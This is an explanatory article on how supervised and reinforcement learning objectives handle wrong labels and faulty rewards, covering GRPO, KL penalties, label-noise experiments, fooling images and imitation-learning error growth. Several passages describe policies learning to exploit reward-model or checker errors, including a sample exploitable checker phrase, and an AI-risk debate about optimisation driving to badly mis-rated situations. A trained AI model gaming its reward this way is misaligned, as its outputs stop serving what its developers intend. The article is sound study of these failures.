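# Objectives in Reinforcement Learning and Supervised Learning, and How Their Errors Grow

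## What each method optimises

Supervised learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a machine-learning model. The model is now usually a neural network, a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In supervised learning, the developers start with inputs and their answers, such as photographs and the name of the object in each, and adjust the parameters until the model gives those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the developers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Reinforcement learning developed through work on games and robots, where it is easy to tell who won or how far the robot walked, but hard to write down the correct move at every moment.

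Developers train large language models with both methods. Once a network has learned to predict ordinary text, they use supervised fine-tuning to make given example answers more probable, and then reinforcement learning on the model's own replies. The scores for these replies usually come from a reward model or an answer checker. A reward model is a network trained on comparisons by human or AI judges to predict which output the judges would prefer. An answer checker, or verifier, is a program or model that marks an output right or wrong.

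All of these signals contain mistakes. Annotators mislabel photographs, answer keys have wrong entries, and a reward model can score a long bad reply above a short good one. Training averages out some of these mistakes and amplifies others until they dominate the model's behaviour. Which happens depends largely on the quantity that training raises or lowers, and on the source of the outputs over which that quantity is averaged.

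### Loss and expected reward

A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs y given an input x, written π(y | x). The term comes from reinforcement learning, but it also applies to an image classifier, which assigns a probability to each possible label, and to a language model, which assigns one to each possible reply.

Supervised learning minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the target answers:

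L = −E[ log π(y | x) ], with the pairs (x, y) taken from the dataset

Here E means "average". A target adds about 0.05 to the sum if the model gives it probability 0.95 and about 3.0 if the model gives it probability 0.05, so the targets the model gives the lowest probability add the most.

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward:

J = E[ r(x, y) ], with x taken from the questions and y sampled from π

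The reward r(x, y) is the score of output y on input x. When the only scores are 1 and 0, J is the probability that the model's output is marked correct.

Supervised learning and reinforcement learning can each be written as either minimisation or maximisation, because maximising J and minimising −J are the same problem. An ascent step on J is numerically identical to a descent step on −J. Supervised learning, for example, can be described as maximising the average log-probability of the targets. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) writes every objective as a loss and flips the sign of any quantity to be maximised. Saying that supervised learning minimises an error while reinforcement learning maximises a reward therefore does not explain how they differ.

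An important difference between L and J is where y comes from. In L, the outputs come from a fixed dataset, so a wrong label appears equally often in every pass. In J, the outputs are on-policy data, meaning samples from the current model, so every update changes the data for the next. *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) describes reinforcement learning as a joint optimisation over the policy and the data it learns from. A scoring mistake in J therefore enters training as often as the policy produces the outputs that trigger it, and that frequency can rise.

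The signals also carry different information. A label gives the answer, while a score rates one attempt without showing what a better one would look like. But a score can measure things for which nobody has a target answer. Jaeger and Geiger give the example of a program's running time, which can be measured but not differentiated. When learning from scores, the policy has to happen to produce good outputs before it can learn from them. Davis and Recht (2025) state in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no policy-gradient method will make progress.

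The optima also differ. Suppose 70% of annotators answer a question with A and 30% with B. If the model gives A probability a, its cross-entropy loss is −0.7 log a − 0.3 log(1 − a), which is smallest at a = 0.7, so the trained model copies the frequencies in the data. If the same votes are used as rewards, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The expected reward is then 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a, which is largest when the model gives all the probability to A (a = 1).

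If A is right, reinforcement learning removes the 30% of mistaken votes that supervised learning keeps. If A is wrong, reinforcement learning increases the error from 70% to 100%. Its optimum depends only on which output scores highest, so a lead of 0.01 would have the same effect as a lead of 0.4.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that a faulty reward is not the cause. Even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration, a language model would end up repeating its single best sentence. If several outputs tie for the top score, any split among them is optimal. However, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that policies still collapse onto a few of them, and that the expected-reward objective causes this more than weak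 exploration does. These claims describe where training would end with unlimited model capacity and time. Real runs stop well short of that, so their results also depend on the path training takes.

### The policy gradient

To follow the path one needs the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which J rises fastest. For a single input,

J = Σ π(y) r(y), so ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

The sum runs over every possible reply, which is hopeless for a language model. The way round is a line of calculus: since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, one can replace ∇π(y) by π(y) ∇ log π(y). The sum then becomes an average over the policy's own samples:

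∇J = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ], with y sampled from π

This is the policy gradient. The oldest algorithm based on it, Ronald Williams's REINFORCE (1992), samples outputs, multiplies each output's ∇ log π by its score, averages the results, and takes a gradient step.

The policy gradient is nearly the same expression as the direction of a supervised step, E[ ∇ log π(y | x) ] with y from the dataset. Davis and Recht say that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning in which the model generates the outputs. Conversely, *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient on a fixed dataset where every target answer has a weight of 1.

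Practitioners rarely multiply by the raw reward. They subtract a baseline b, a number that does not depend on y. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient alone, because the average of ∇ log π under π is Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0, but a good baseline makes the estimate much less noisy. The natural choice is the policy's average reward on the same input, and the result is the advantage, how much better an output scored than that average:

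A(x, y) = r(x, y) − E[ r(x, y′) ], with y′ sampled from π

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the policy averages 0.9, an output that scores 0.8 becomes less likely, even if it is good.

### One wrong answer under both methods

Take a question with three possible answers. The model gives A probability 0.70, B 0.25 and C 0.05. The right answer is A, but the answer key lists C.

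The model computes these probabilities from three raw numbers, the logits, by the softmax function: exponentiate each logit and divide by the total. For softmax, the derivative of log π(y) with respect to logit k is 1 − π(k) if k is the answer y, and −π(k) otherwise. A supervised step on the target C therefore pushes the logits of A, B and C by

(−0.70, −0.25, +0.95)

which is the target vector (0, 0, 1) minus the current probabilities, the standard form that *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) also gives, with the sign reversed because it describes the loss.

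For reinforcement learning, suppose the checker uses the same faulty key, so that C earns 1 and the others 0. The expected reward is 0.05. On each logit the expected push is the probability of that answer times its advantage, an identity that *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) derives step by step. For A that makes 0.70 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.035, for B 0.25 × (−0.05) = −0.0125, and for C 0.05 × 0.95 = +0.0475. Together:

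(−0.035, −0.0125, +0.0475) = 0.05 × (−0.70, −0.25, +0.95)

The reinforcement gradient is the supervised gradient multiplied by p, the probability of C. Here p is 0.05, so the reinforcement gradient has the same direction but is twenty times smaller. The supervised push on C is 1 − p, which starts at 0.95 and shrinks as C becomes more likely. The reinforcement push on C is p(1 − p), which starts at 0.0475, grows until p reaches 0.5, and then shrinks because there is less left to gain.

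At the start of training, a policy that rarely gives the wrong answer C is therefore fairly safe from an answer key that marks C correct, because the policy has to produce C before C can be rewarded. This protection comes from C being rare, so an equally rare right answer gets the same twentyfold discount. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) describes this as a general pattern in which most of the gradient comes from outputs that were already probable when the outputs come from the policy.

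Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, show how severe this can be. They trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on ImageNet, with a reward of 1 for the correct class and 0 for any other. With the same network and labels, cross-entropy training improved steadily, while REINFORCE, starting from very low success rates, made no meaningful progress even with a very large number of samples per image. The expected-reward gradient is ∇p and the likelihood gradient is ∇ log p = ∇p / p, so the expected-reward gradient is p times the likelihood gradient. This is the factor of 0.05 in the earlier example.

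A wrong key rewards C and withholds the reward from A. If the checker instead accepts A and also accepts C by mistake, the expected reward is 0.75, and the expected pushes on the logits are 0.70 × 0.25 = +0.175 for A, 0.25 × (−0.75) = −0.1875 for B and 0.05 × 0.25 = +0.0125 for C. C's logit still rises, but A's rises fourteen times as much, so the ratio of A's probability to C's increases. Whether a false mark of "correct" does harm thus depends on which other answers to the same question are rewarded.

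### Group-relative advantages

To compute an advantage one needs the policy's average score on the input, which nobody knows exactly. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, trains a second network to estimate it, typically one as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. For each question the policy samples a group of G outputs, the reward model or checker scores them, and output i receives the advantage

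A(i) = ( r(i) − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )

Every token (word or piece of a word) in output i gets this same number. The full GRPO objective also clips a probability ratio to limit how far one update can move the policy, and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

DeepSeekMath sampled 64 outputs per question. If C has probability 0.05, a group of 64 contains at least one C about 96% of the time, and typically about three. With exactly three, the group's mean reward is 0.047 and its standard deviation is 0.211, so each C gets an advantage of about +4.5 and each of the other 61 outputs gets about −0.22. With only 8 samples, C is absent about two times in three. All the rewards and advantages are then 0, and the model learns nothing from the question in that round. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human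 Feedback* (2025), GRPO uses many samples per question because an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) attributes the change of objective to dividing by the standard deviation, since subtracting the group mean is just a baseline. For rewards of 1 and 0 the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so on average GRPO multiplies the expected-reward gradient on each question by 1/√(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.05 this multiplier is about 4.6, which raises the factor of 0.05 in the worked example to about 0.23. As C gains probability, the push on its logit compares as follows.

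| Probability of C | Supervised learning | Expected reward | GRPO (large group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.30 |

GRPO's response to a rarely produced wrong answer is more than four times as strong as that of plain expected reward, and it is stronger than that of supervised learning once C exceeds one half. The weight 1/√(p(1 − p)) also grows without limit as p nears 0 or 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that very easy and very hard questions can have a tiny standard deviation, and that dividing by it can make the gradients unstable. Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), drops this division, along with division by output length, and so returns to an ordinary unbiased baseline.

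Davis and Recht show that, for rewards of 1 and 0, each of these algorithms optimises the average of some increasing function of p: p itself for REINFORCE, something close to log p for methods that train only on the correct samples, and something close to the arcsine of √p for GRPO. A sufficiently flexible model has the same optimum under all of them, with all the probability on answers marked correct, and Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the functions to plain p. Tajwar and colleagues regard log p as the principled choice and expected reward as its first-order approximation. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Davis and Recht's argument is about the optimum, and they allow that the choice of function may affect the path training takes to reach it. The ImageNet result bears on that path. If the answer key is wrong, any weight that helps a model learn rare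 right answers will also help it learn rare wrong answers that are marked correct.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

To keep a language model from collapsing onto whatever scores highest, developers often add a penalty based on KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(a ‖ b) = Σ a(y) log( a(y) / b(y) )

The KL divergence is zero when a and b are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. If a is (0.95, 0.05) and b is (0.5, 0.5), then KL(a ‖ b) is about 0.49 and KL(b ‖ a) is about 0.83. The two differ because the average is taken over the first distribution, so a mismatch on any outcome is weighted by that outcome's probability under the first distribution.

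The penalised objective is

J(β) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and β sets the price of leaving it. Unlike plain expected reward, this has an optimum one can write down. Fix an input and require the probabilities to sum to 1, with a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works out,

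r(y) − β( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y), and calling the solution q:

q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1, so the policy is proportional to the reference times exp(r/β). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that this maximiser is unique and traces the formula to control theory, where Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen had versions of it in the 2000s, well before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

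Outputs with equal scores therefore keep the relative frequencies they had in the reference model, so the penalty preserves variety among ties. An output with zero probability under π₀ stays at zero whatever its score. The odds between any two outputs change by a factor of exp(difference in score / β), so the size of a scoring error matters only in relation to β.

Suppose two answers start with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, and the reward model wrongly scores the second 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, the second answer's odds rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and its probability rises from 0.05 to about 0.125. At β = 0.01, with the same reward error, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and its probability rises to about 0.999. The wrong answer reaches half the probability near β = 0.034. DeepSeekMath used β = 0.04, which in this example would give the wrong answer a probability of about 0.39. However,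 GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which changes their scale, so this figure does not apply directly to that paper's training run.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that real networks can represent only some distributions and may be unable to reach q. As β shrinks, any difference in score between two reachable policies eventually outweighs closeness to the base model. The highest-scoring reachable policies tend to be narrow, repeating a few acceptable outputs. The paper therefore predicts, qualitatively, that a policy trained with a small β can lose nearly all of the base model's variety, even though the penalty is meant to protect it.

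### Forward and reverse KL

With KL divergence in hand one can write both methods as attempts to match a target distribution. For supervised learning, let d(y | x) be the frequencies of the answers in the data. Then

cross-entropy loss = KL(d ‖ π) + entropy of d

and since the entropy of the data does not depend on the model, minimising the loss is the same as minimising KL(d ‖ π), the forward KL. For reinforcement learning with the penalty, take logarithms in the formula for q, solve for r, and substitute the result into J(β). The terms with π₀ cancel and leave

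J(β) = −β KL(π ‖ q) + β log Z(x)

Because Z does not depend on π, maximising J(β) is the same as minimising the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ q). *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), a study of why fine-tuning makes models forget, gives both derivations side by side. Without the penalty (β = 0), the formula for q is undefined, and maximising reward is not equivalent to minimising a KL divergence from any fixed target of this form.

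The direction of the KL divergence determines which mismatches are penalised most. Forward KL averages over the data, so the loss becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to an answer in the data, even a mislabelled one. Reverse KL averages over the model's outputs, so it penalises the model lightly for missing some of the target distribution and heavily for producing outputs that the target makes very unlikely. For this reason, forward KL is usually called "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

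*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to match a teacher distribution, once with forward KL and once with reverse KL, keeping every other setting the same. On recent news facts that were new to the model, forward KL reached 38.00% accuracy and reverse KL reached 11.00%. On a tool-use task where the model already scored 34.02%, forward KL reached 66.30% and reverse KL reached 55.67%. These results cover only one model and two tasks, but they fit the arithmetic of the worked example, where an average over the model's own outputs gives little weight to outputs it hardly ever produces.

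However, the labels can mislead because, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out, the penalty in reinforcement learning also determines the target. With weak regularisation and equal rewards for all correct answers, the target is often concentrated on a few outputs, and switching the penalty to forward KL does not change that. In the example with β = 0.01, a policy that matched the target q perfectly would still assign probability 0.999 to the wrong answer, whichever KL direction was used to match it.

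Reinforcement learning also minimises a forward KL, in a sense. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider rewards of 1 and 0 and use the policy's own successful outputs as the target, held fixed for one update. A REINFORCE step is then an ordinary likelihood step toward that target, with extra weight on questions the model already answers well. After the update, the model generates new outputs and the target changes. This view seems more useful for thinking about errors. A supervised target contains a fixed share of mistakes, whereas the reinforcement target contains whatever the current policy produces and the checker accepts, so an accepted mistake that gains probability in one round takes a larger share of the accepted outputs in the next.

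### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

The true reward is the score that would express exactly what the designers want. In training, they use a proxy reward, which can differ from the true one. Labels can likewise differ from the truth, and different kinds of label error behave very differently.

A random error is a wrong label or score that does not depend on any feature of the output beyond its correctness. For example, a checker might reverse one verdict in ten at random. Averaged over many samples, a correct answer would then earn 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.1, so correct answers would still score higher, but by a smaller margin.

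A systematic error follows from some feature of the input or output. The wrong key in the worked example is systematic because it favours C on that question every time, so further sampling doesn't average it out. Human judgements contain many such errors. Korbak and colleagues mention crowdworkers with a bias towards particular varieties of language, and samples of annotators drawn only from the United States or only from the United States and Southeast Asia. They also report that annotators in two well-known studies agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. Some of that disagreement is random error from carelessness, but some arises because people want different things, and a reward model can learn whichever preference was more common among the people hired.

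An exploitable error is a systematic error that rewards bad outputs and that the policy can learn to trigger. A checker would have an exploitable error if it accepted any solution ending in "therefore the answer is correct". Some systematic errors are not exploitable. If a checker rejects right answers written as fractions, the policy learns to write decimals, which does little harm. Reward models are prone to exploitable errors because, like other neural networks, they have adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause badly wrong outputs. Korbak and colleagues note that language models trained against a reward model can find and use these inputs.

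Supervised learning can copy a systematic error at the rate at which it appears in the data, but it does not reward the model for finding more errors of the same kind. In reinforcement learning, the policy searches for reward by sampling its own outputs, and training runs draw many samples. DeepSeekMath used about 144,000 questions with 64 outputs each, so a single pass produces about nine million outputs. A trick that the policy finds once in 100,000 attempts would appear about ninety times in that pass.

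## Image classifiers trained on wrong labels

An experimenter can easily test how supervised learning handles wrong labels by corrupting a known share of the labels and measuring accuracy on clean ones. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) did this in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* with MNIST (handwritten digits in ten classes), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They kept one correct label for every training image and added α more copies of the image, each with a label picked at random from all the classes.

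With α = 100, a small convolutional network still classified 91% of the MNIST test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10 with α = 10, a 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy. On ImageNet with α = 5, an 18-layer network had the right class among its top five predictions 70% of the time. Simpler networks lost more accuracy. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, fell to 40% on MNIST at α = 100. Rolnick and colleagues tried four learning rates (step sizes) at every noise level and kept the best, so these figures are for well-tuned runs.

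A random MNIST label is right one time in ten, so with 100 random labels for every clean one, about 11 labels in every 101 were correct. Pure guessing would get 10.1 right, so the margin to learn from was still very thin.

### Why the right label stays ahead

With α = 20, an image of a 3 appears in 21 copies. One copy is always labeled 3. The other twenty labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, averaging two each. On average, then, the label 3 appears three times and every other digit twice. Six in seven labels are wrong, but the correct label is still the most common.

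An ideally trained network copies these frequencies, giving 3 a probability of 3/21, or 0.14, and every other digit 0.095. Test accuracy counts only the most probable class, which is 3, so the network scores 100%. Its probabilities still contain the label errors, so if it answered by sampling from them, it would be wrong 86% of the time.

Training reaches this result because, as Rolnick and colleagues describe it, the noise shrinks the true gradient without changing its direction. With the same label frequencies, an untrained network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 receives an average push on the logits (label frequencies minus current probabilities) of +0.043 for the 3 and −0.0048 for each of the others. Clean labels would give +0.9 and −0.1, which is the same direction and 21 times larger. When Rolnick and colleagues trained on the exact average loss, with no sampling of labels,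 accuracy did not fall as α rose. In a batch of ordinary size, the effects of the random labels cancel only approximately, which is why larger batches and lower learning rates helped.

Wrong labels also need enough data to cancel out. With N labels in total, the right label's expected lead over any wrong one is N/(1 + α), while the chance fluctuation in that lead grows like √N. For the lead to exceed this fluctuation, N has to grow in proportion to (1 + α)², so the number of clean labels has to grow in proportion to 1 + α. Going from α = 10 to α = 50 should then require about 4.6 times as many clean labels. On MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 clean labels for 90% accuracy at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50, five times as many.

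For a general condition, suppose each label is wrong with probability η, and the wrong labels spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. The right label leads as long as

1 − η > η / (K − 1), which is the same as η < (K − 1) / K

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved that certain networks trained on partly wrong labels, with no special treatment of the noise, still approach the best achievable accuracy as the data grow without limit. This holds as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong with ten classes, or fewer than 50% with two.

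The condition fails when one wrong label becomes as common as the right one. Rolnick and colleagues tested this on MNIST at α = 20 by skewing the random labels toward particular classes. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one, and it dropped to about half when the two were equally common. It made little difference whether networks easily confuse the favoured wrong class with the right one. When the wrong label is more common than the right one, the loss is smallest if the wrong label gets the highest probability, so a well-trained network will give the wrong answer.

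In these experiments, the wrong label can depend on the true class but never on the individual image, whereas real annotators' errors depend on the image too. Suppose a tenth of all sevens have a crossbar, and annotators label four out of five of those as 1. Only 8% of sevens then have a wrong label, and errors at that rate would barely reduce accuracy if they were scattered over all sevens. But most crossed sevens are labelled 1, so a network that can detect the crossbar will learn to call every crossed seven a 1. Training on more data of the same kind makes it repeat this mistake more reliably. A test set labelled by the same annotators would also count the answer as correct, and Rolnick and colleagues say evaluation still needs test sets vetted by experts.

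### Memorising random labels

A network can fit each wrong label individually instead of averaging the labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and trained standard networks on the result. One of them, a version of Google's Inception with 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels, the same network reached 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels. Networks also fitted labels for images made of random pixels.

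*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a puzzle. The classical explanation for good test results is that the model can only represent fairly simple functions. Such a model could not fit random labels, so its training error would stay high. But these networks reached low training error on random labels, and the same networks do well on new images when trained on true labels.

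Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the labels. The network fitted every training set perfectly, including the wrong labels, and the test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. They conclude that networks learn whatever signal remains and fit the rest by brute force.

This is consistent with the results of Rolnick and colleagues, who held the number of clean labels fixed. Zhang and colleagues replaced clean labels, so adding noise also left fewer correct examples, and Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more damage than adding noisy ones. The consistency of the labels may also matter. Each image in the random-label experiment kept the same label in every pass, while in the α experiments the same image came with contradictory labels, which no function can fit. That can't be the whole explanation, because Rolnick and colleagues got essentially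 the same accuracy when they gave the noisy labels to fresh images.

### Noisy fine-tuning data for language models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning three open language models to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, after flipping a share of the training labels. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
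|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the right label still leads by 60% to 40%, a margin of 20 percentage points, compared with one point for the MNIST network at α = 100. With unlimited data, the flipped labels should not have reduced accuracy, but Qwen2 ended up not far above chance. So in practice it isn't enough for the right label to be the most common one. Limited data and memorisation are the likely reasons, though the experiment doesn't separate them. Individual cells deserve little weight, since Llama-2 did better with 30% of its labels wrong than with none.

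Results on writing tasks were mixed. With 40% of the reference translations replaced by unrelated sentences, Llama-2's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, fell only from 52.0 to 50.4. This is roughly what one would expect from the ten-class example, because unrelated sentences rarely agree with one another, so no single wrong translation becomes common. But random wrong answers in a question-answering task cut Qwen2's score from 68.0 to 49.7, so scattering the errors widely does not reliably protect a model.

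The old result from image classifiers therefore carries over to language models for modest amounts of random error, but not for the extreme ratios. It carries over least for the errors that people make. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites Zhu and colleagues (2022), who found that BERT, an earlier language model, withstood artificial label noise but degraded substantially when the errors depended on the content of the example. Language models also often sample their words from their probabilities, so a minority error that an image classifier would never show can appear in their replies.

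### Searching for the inputs a classifier scores highest

In all these experiments, the test inputs came from the same source as the training inputs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, took networks trained on ordinary labels, held their parameters fixed, and searched for the image x that maximises π(y | x) for a chosen class y. The classifier's probability then acts as a proxy reward, and the image is the output being rewarded.

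The main tool was an evolutionary algorithm that starts from random images, mutates them, and keeps a mutant whenever the network gives it a higher probability for some class than it gave any earlier image. The MNIST network misread only 0.94% of real test digits. Yet in fewer than 50 generations, the search found images of television-like static for every digit that the network labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

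ImageNet networks were harder to fool with raw pixels. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had images above 99%. A second version of the search, which built images from smooth, repeating patterns, reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence on natural photographs. These images often contained a feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or the orange of a starfish against blue. Some of them also fooled networks that were not used in the search.

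Wrong labels did not cause this. There are about 10^1,888 possible 28 × 28 greyscale images, and MNIST has 60,000 training images. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier, which only learns boundaries between classes, assigns each class a region far larger than the area its training images occupy. An image deep inside such a region gets a high probability even if it resembles nothing in the training data. The error rate of 0.94% is an average over real digits, which almost never fall in the parts of these regions far from the training images, but a search for the highest score leads there. The network can therefore classify real digits accurately even though its scores are useless for defining what a digit looks like.

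Adding the fooling images to the training data under their own label failed on MNIST. After 15 rounds the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, and the search still found new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Part of that gain came from the network learning to detect the style of the image generator, since it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from a similar generator into the new class. Restricting the search also helped a little. When Nguyen and colleagues followed the gradient instead of evolving images, a penalty on extreme pixel values made the results more recognisable but slightly lowered the network's confidence, a trade-off similar to that of the KL penalty.

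### Do label-noise results show that biased ratings are cheap?

Zack M. Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a dialogue between two fictional characters about whether training on human feedback can produce safe AI. Doomimir expects advanced AI to kill everyone, partly because human raters make mistakes and training favours behaviour that exploits those mistakes. Simplicia replies with the MNIST result, in which a network learned digits from twenty noisy labels for every clean one, and asks why biased ratings should reduce performance by more than a little.

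Simplicia strengthens the first argument with a second, which challenges the counting argument for doom. The counting argument is that almost none of the goals a powerful system could have are friendly, so training will probably produce a bad one. By similar reasoning, large networks should always overfit, because they can represent far more functions that fit only the training data than functions that also work on new data. Zhang and colleagues' networks could have memorised their training data, but with true labels they learned to recognise objects. A commenter who sided with Simplicia added that giving a large share of one class the same wrong label is already a simple, predictable error, and that it barely hurt accuracy.

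The usual reply comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In item 20 of his list of reasons for pessimism, which the earlier dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* examines, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their ratings also predicts their errors. In the comments on Davis's dialogue, a defender of this view pointed to the skewed-label experiment. Accuracy held up only while the right label was the most common. Even before a wrong label became as common as the right one, the network had presumably learned the bias too, but accuracy didn't show this because it counts only the top class. Another commenter objected that ImageNet accuracy fell as noise rose, even though the right label was always the most common. A shortage of data could explain that drop.

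The reply has the stronger case about what the experiment shows. The label-noise results give reason to expect that the network will learn a wrong answer when most raters agree on it, as with the crossed sevens. MNIST provides no evidence about how often that happens with human ratings.

A learned bias isn't necessarily lethal, either. One participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* asks why a model of human ratings that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be a catastrophe. The other answers that it needn't be if it is roughly right everywhere, but that strong optimisation will lead to any situations where the ratings are wildly wrong. The questioner suggests that enough examples, perhaps a trillion, might constrain the model in every way that matters. The retraining experiments of Nguyen and colleagues give some support to both participants, since extra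 examples helped on ImageNet but made no difference on MNIST.

The commenters also argued over experiments at OpenAI in which a strong language model learned from a weaker one's labels. These experiments are closer to the real question because the weaker model's mistakes follow patterns and the researchers had the correct answers to compare with. One commenter estimated from the charts that the weak model was right about 60% of the time on language tasks and that the strong model repeated about 70% of its mistakes, so both would be wrong in the same way on 28% of all answers. Others replied that two similar models share some mistakes even when both learn from correct labels, and that larger strong models repeated fewer of the weak model's mistakes. But the strong model copied the weak model's errors heavily in a further test where those errors were easy to predict.

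## Copying an expert one step at a time

When a policy steers a car or writes a paragraph, each action changes its next input. One mistake can therefore lead to more, even if the policy was trained by supervised learning and every label was correct. In image classification, by contrast, mislabeling one photograph doesn't affect the next.

The simplest way to train a policy to copy an expert is behaviour cloning. Developers record each state, meaning whatever the expert could see at that moment, and the action the expert took. They then train a model to predict the action from the state, using no reward and treating every step as a separate example.

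*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a linear controller trained to copy a human driver in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The controller chose the steering from a shrunken image of the screen. Recording more of the human's laps did not reduce the number of times the kart fell off. The laps were nearly all alike, so they contained little about how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles because the demonstrations never included that position.

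The loss also doesn't measure the consequences of an error. The lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning* compare driving 5 mph too slowly on a highway with creeping forward at 4 mph in a garage instead of backing out at 1 mph. Both actions are off by 5 mph, so cloning may penalize them about equally.

### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse the learner can do than the expert. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner's action differs from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the states the expert visits. The bound follows from two observations.

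Until its first mistake, the learner is in states that the expert would also have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε(t), the learner's error rate on the expert's states at that step. After the mistake the learner may be somewhere the training data do not cover, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 on each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps, counting step t itself. Adding up over t,

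extra cost ≤ Σ ε(t) (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ ε(t) = T²ε

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, T²ε is 100. If each mistake cost 1 and had no further effect, the expected cost would be Tε = 1. The chance of making no mistakes in 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

A bound of 100 is uninformative here, because the total cost over 100 steps cannot exceed 100. The growth is easier to see on shorter tasks. In the middle column of the table, the learner has an independent 1% chance of making an error at each step, and every step from the first error onwards has a cost of 1.

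| Steps | Errors do not compound (Tε) | No recovery after the first error | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.97 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

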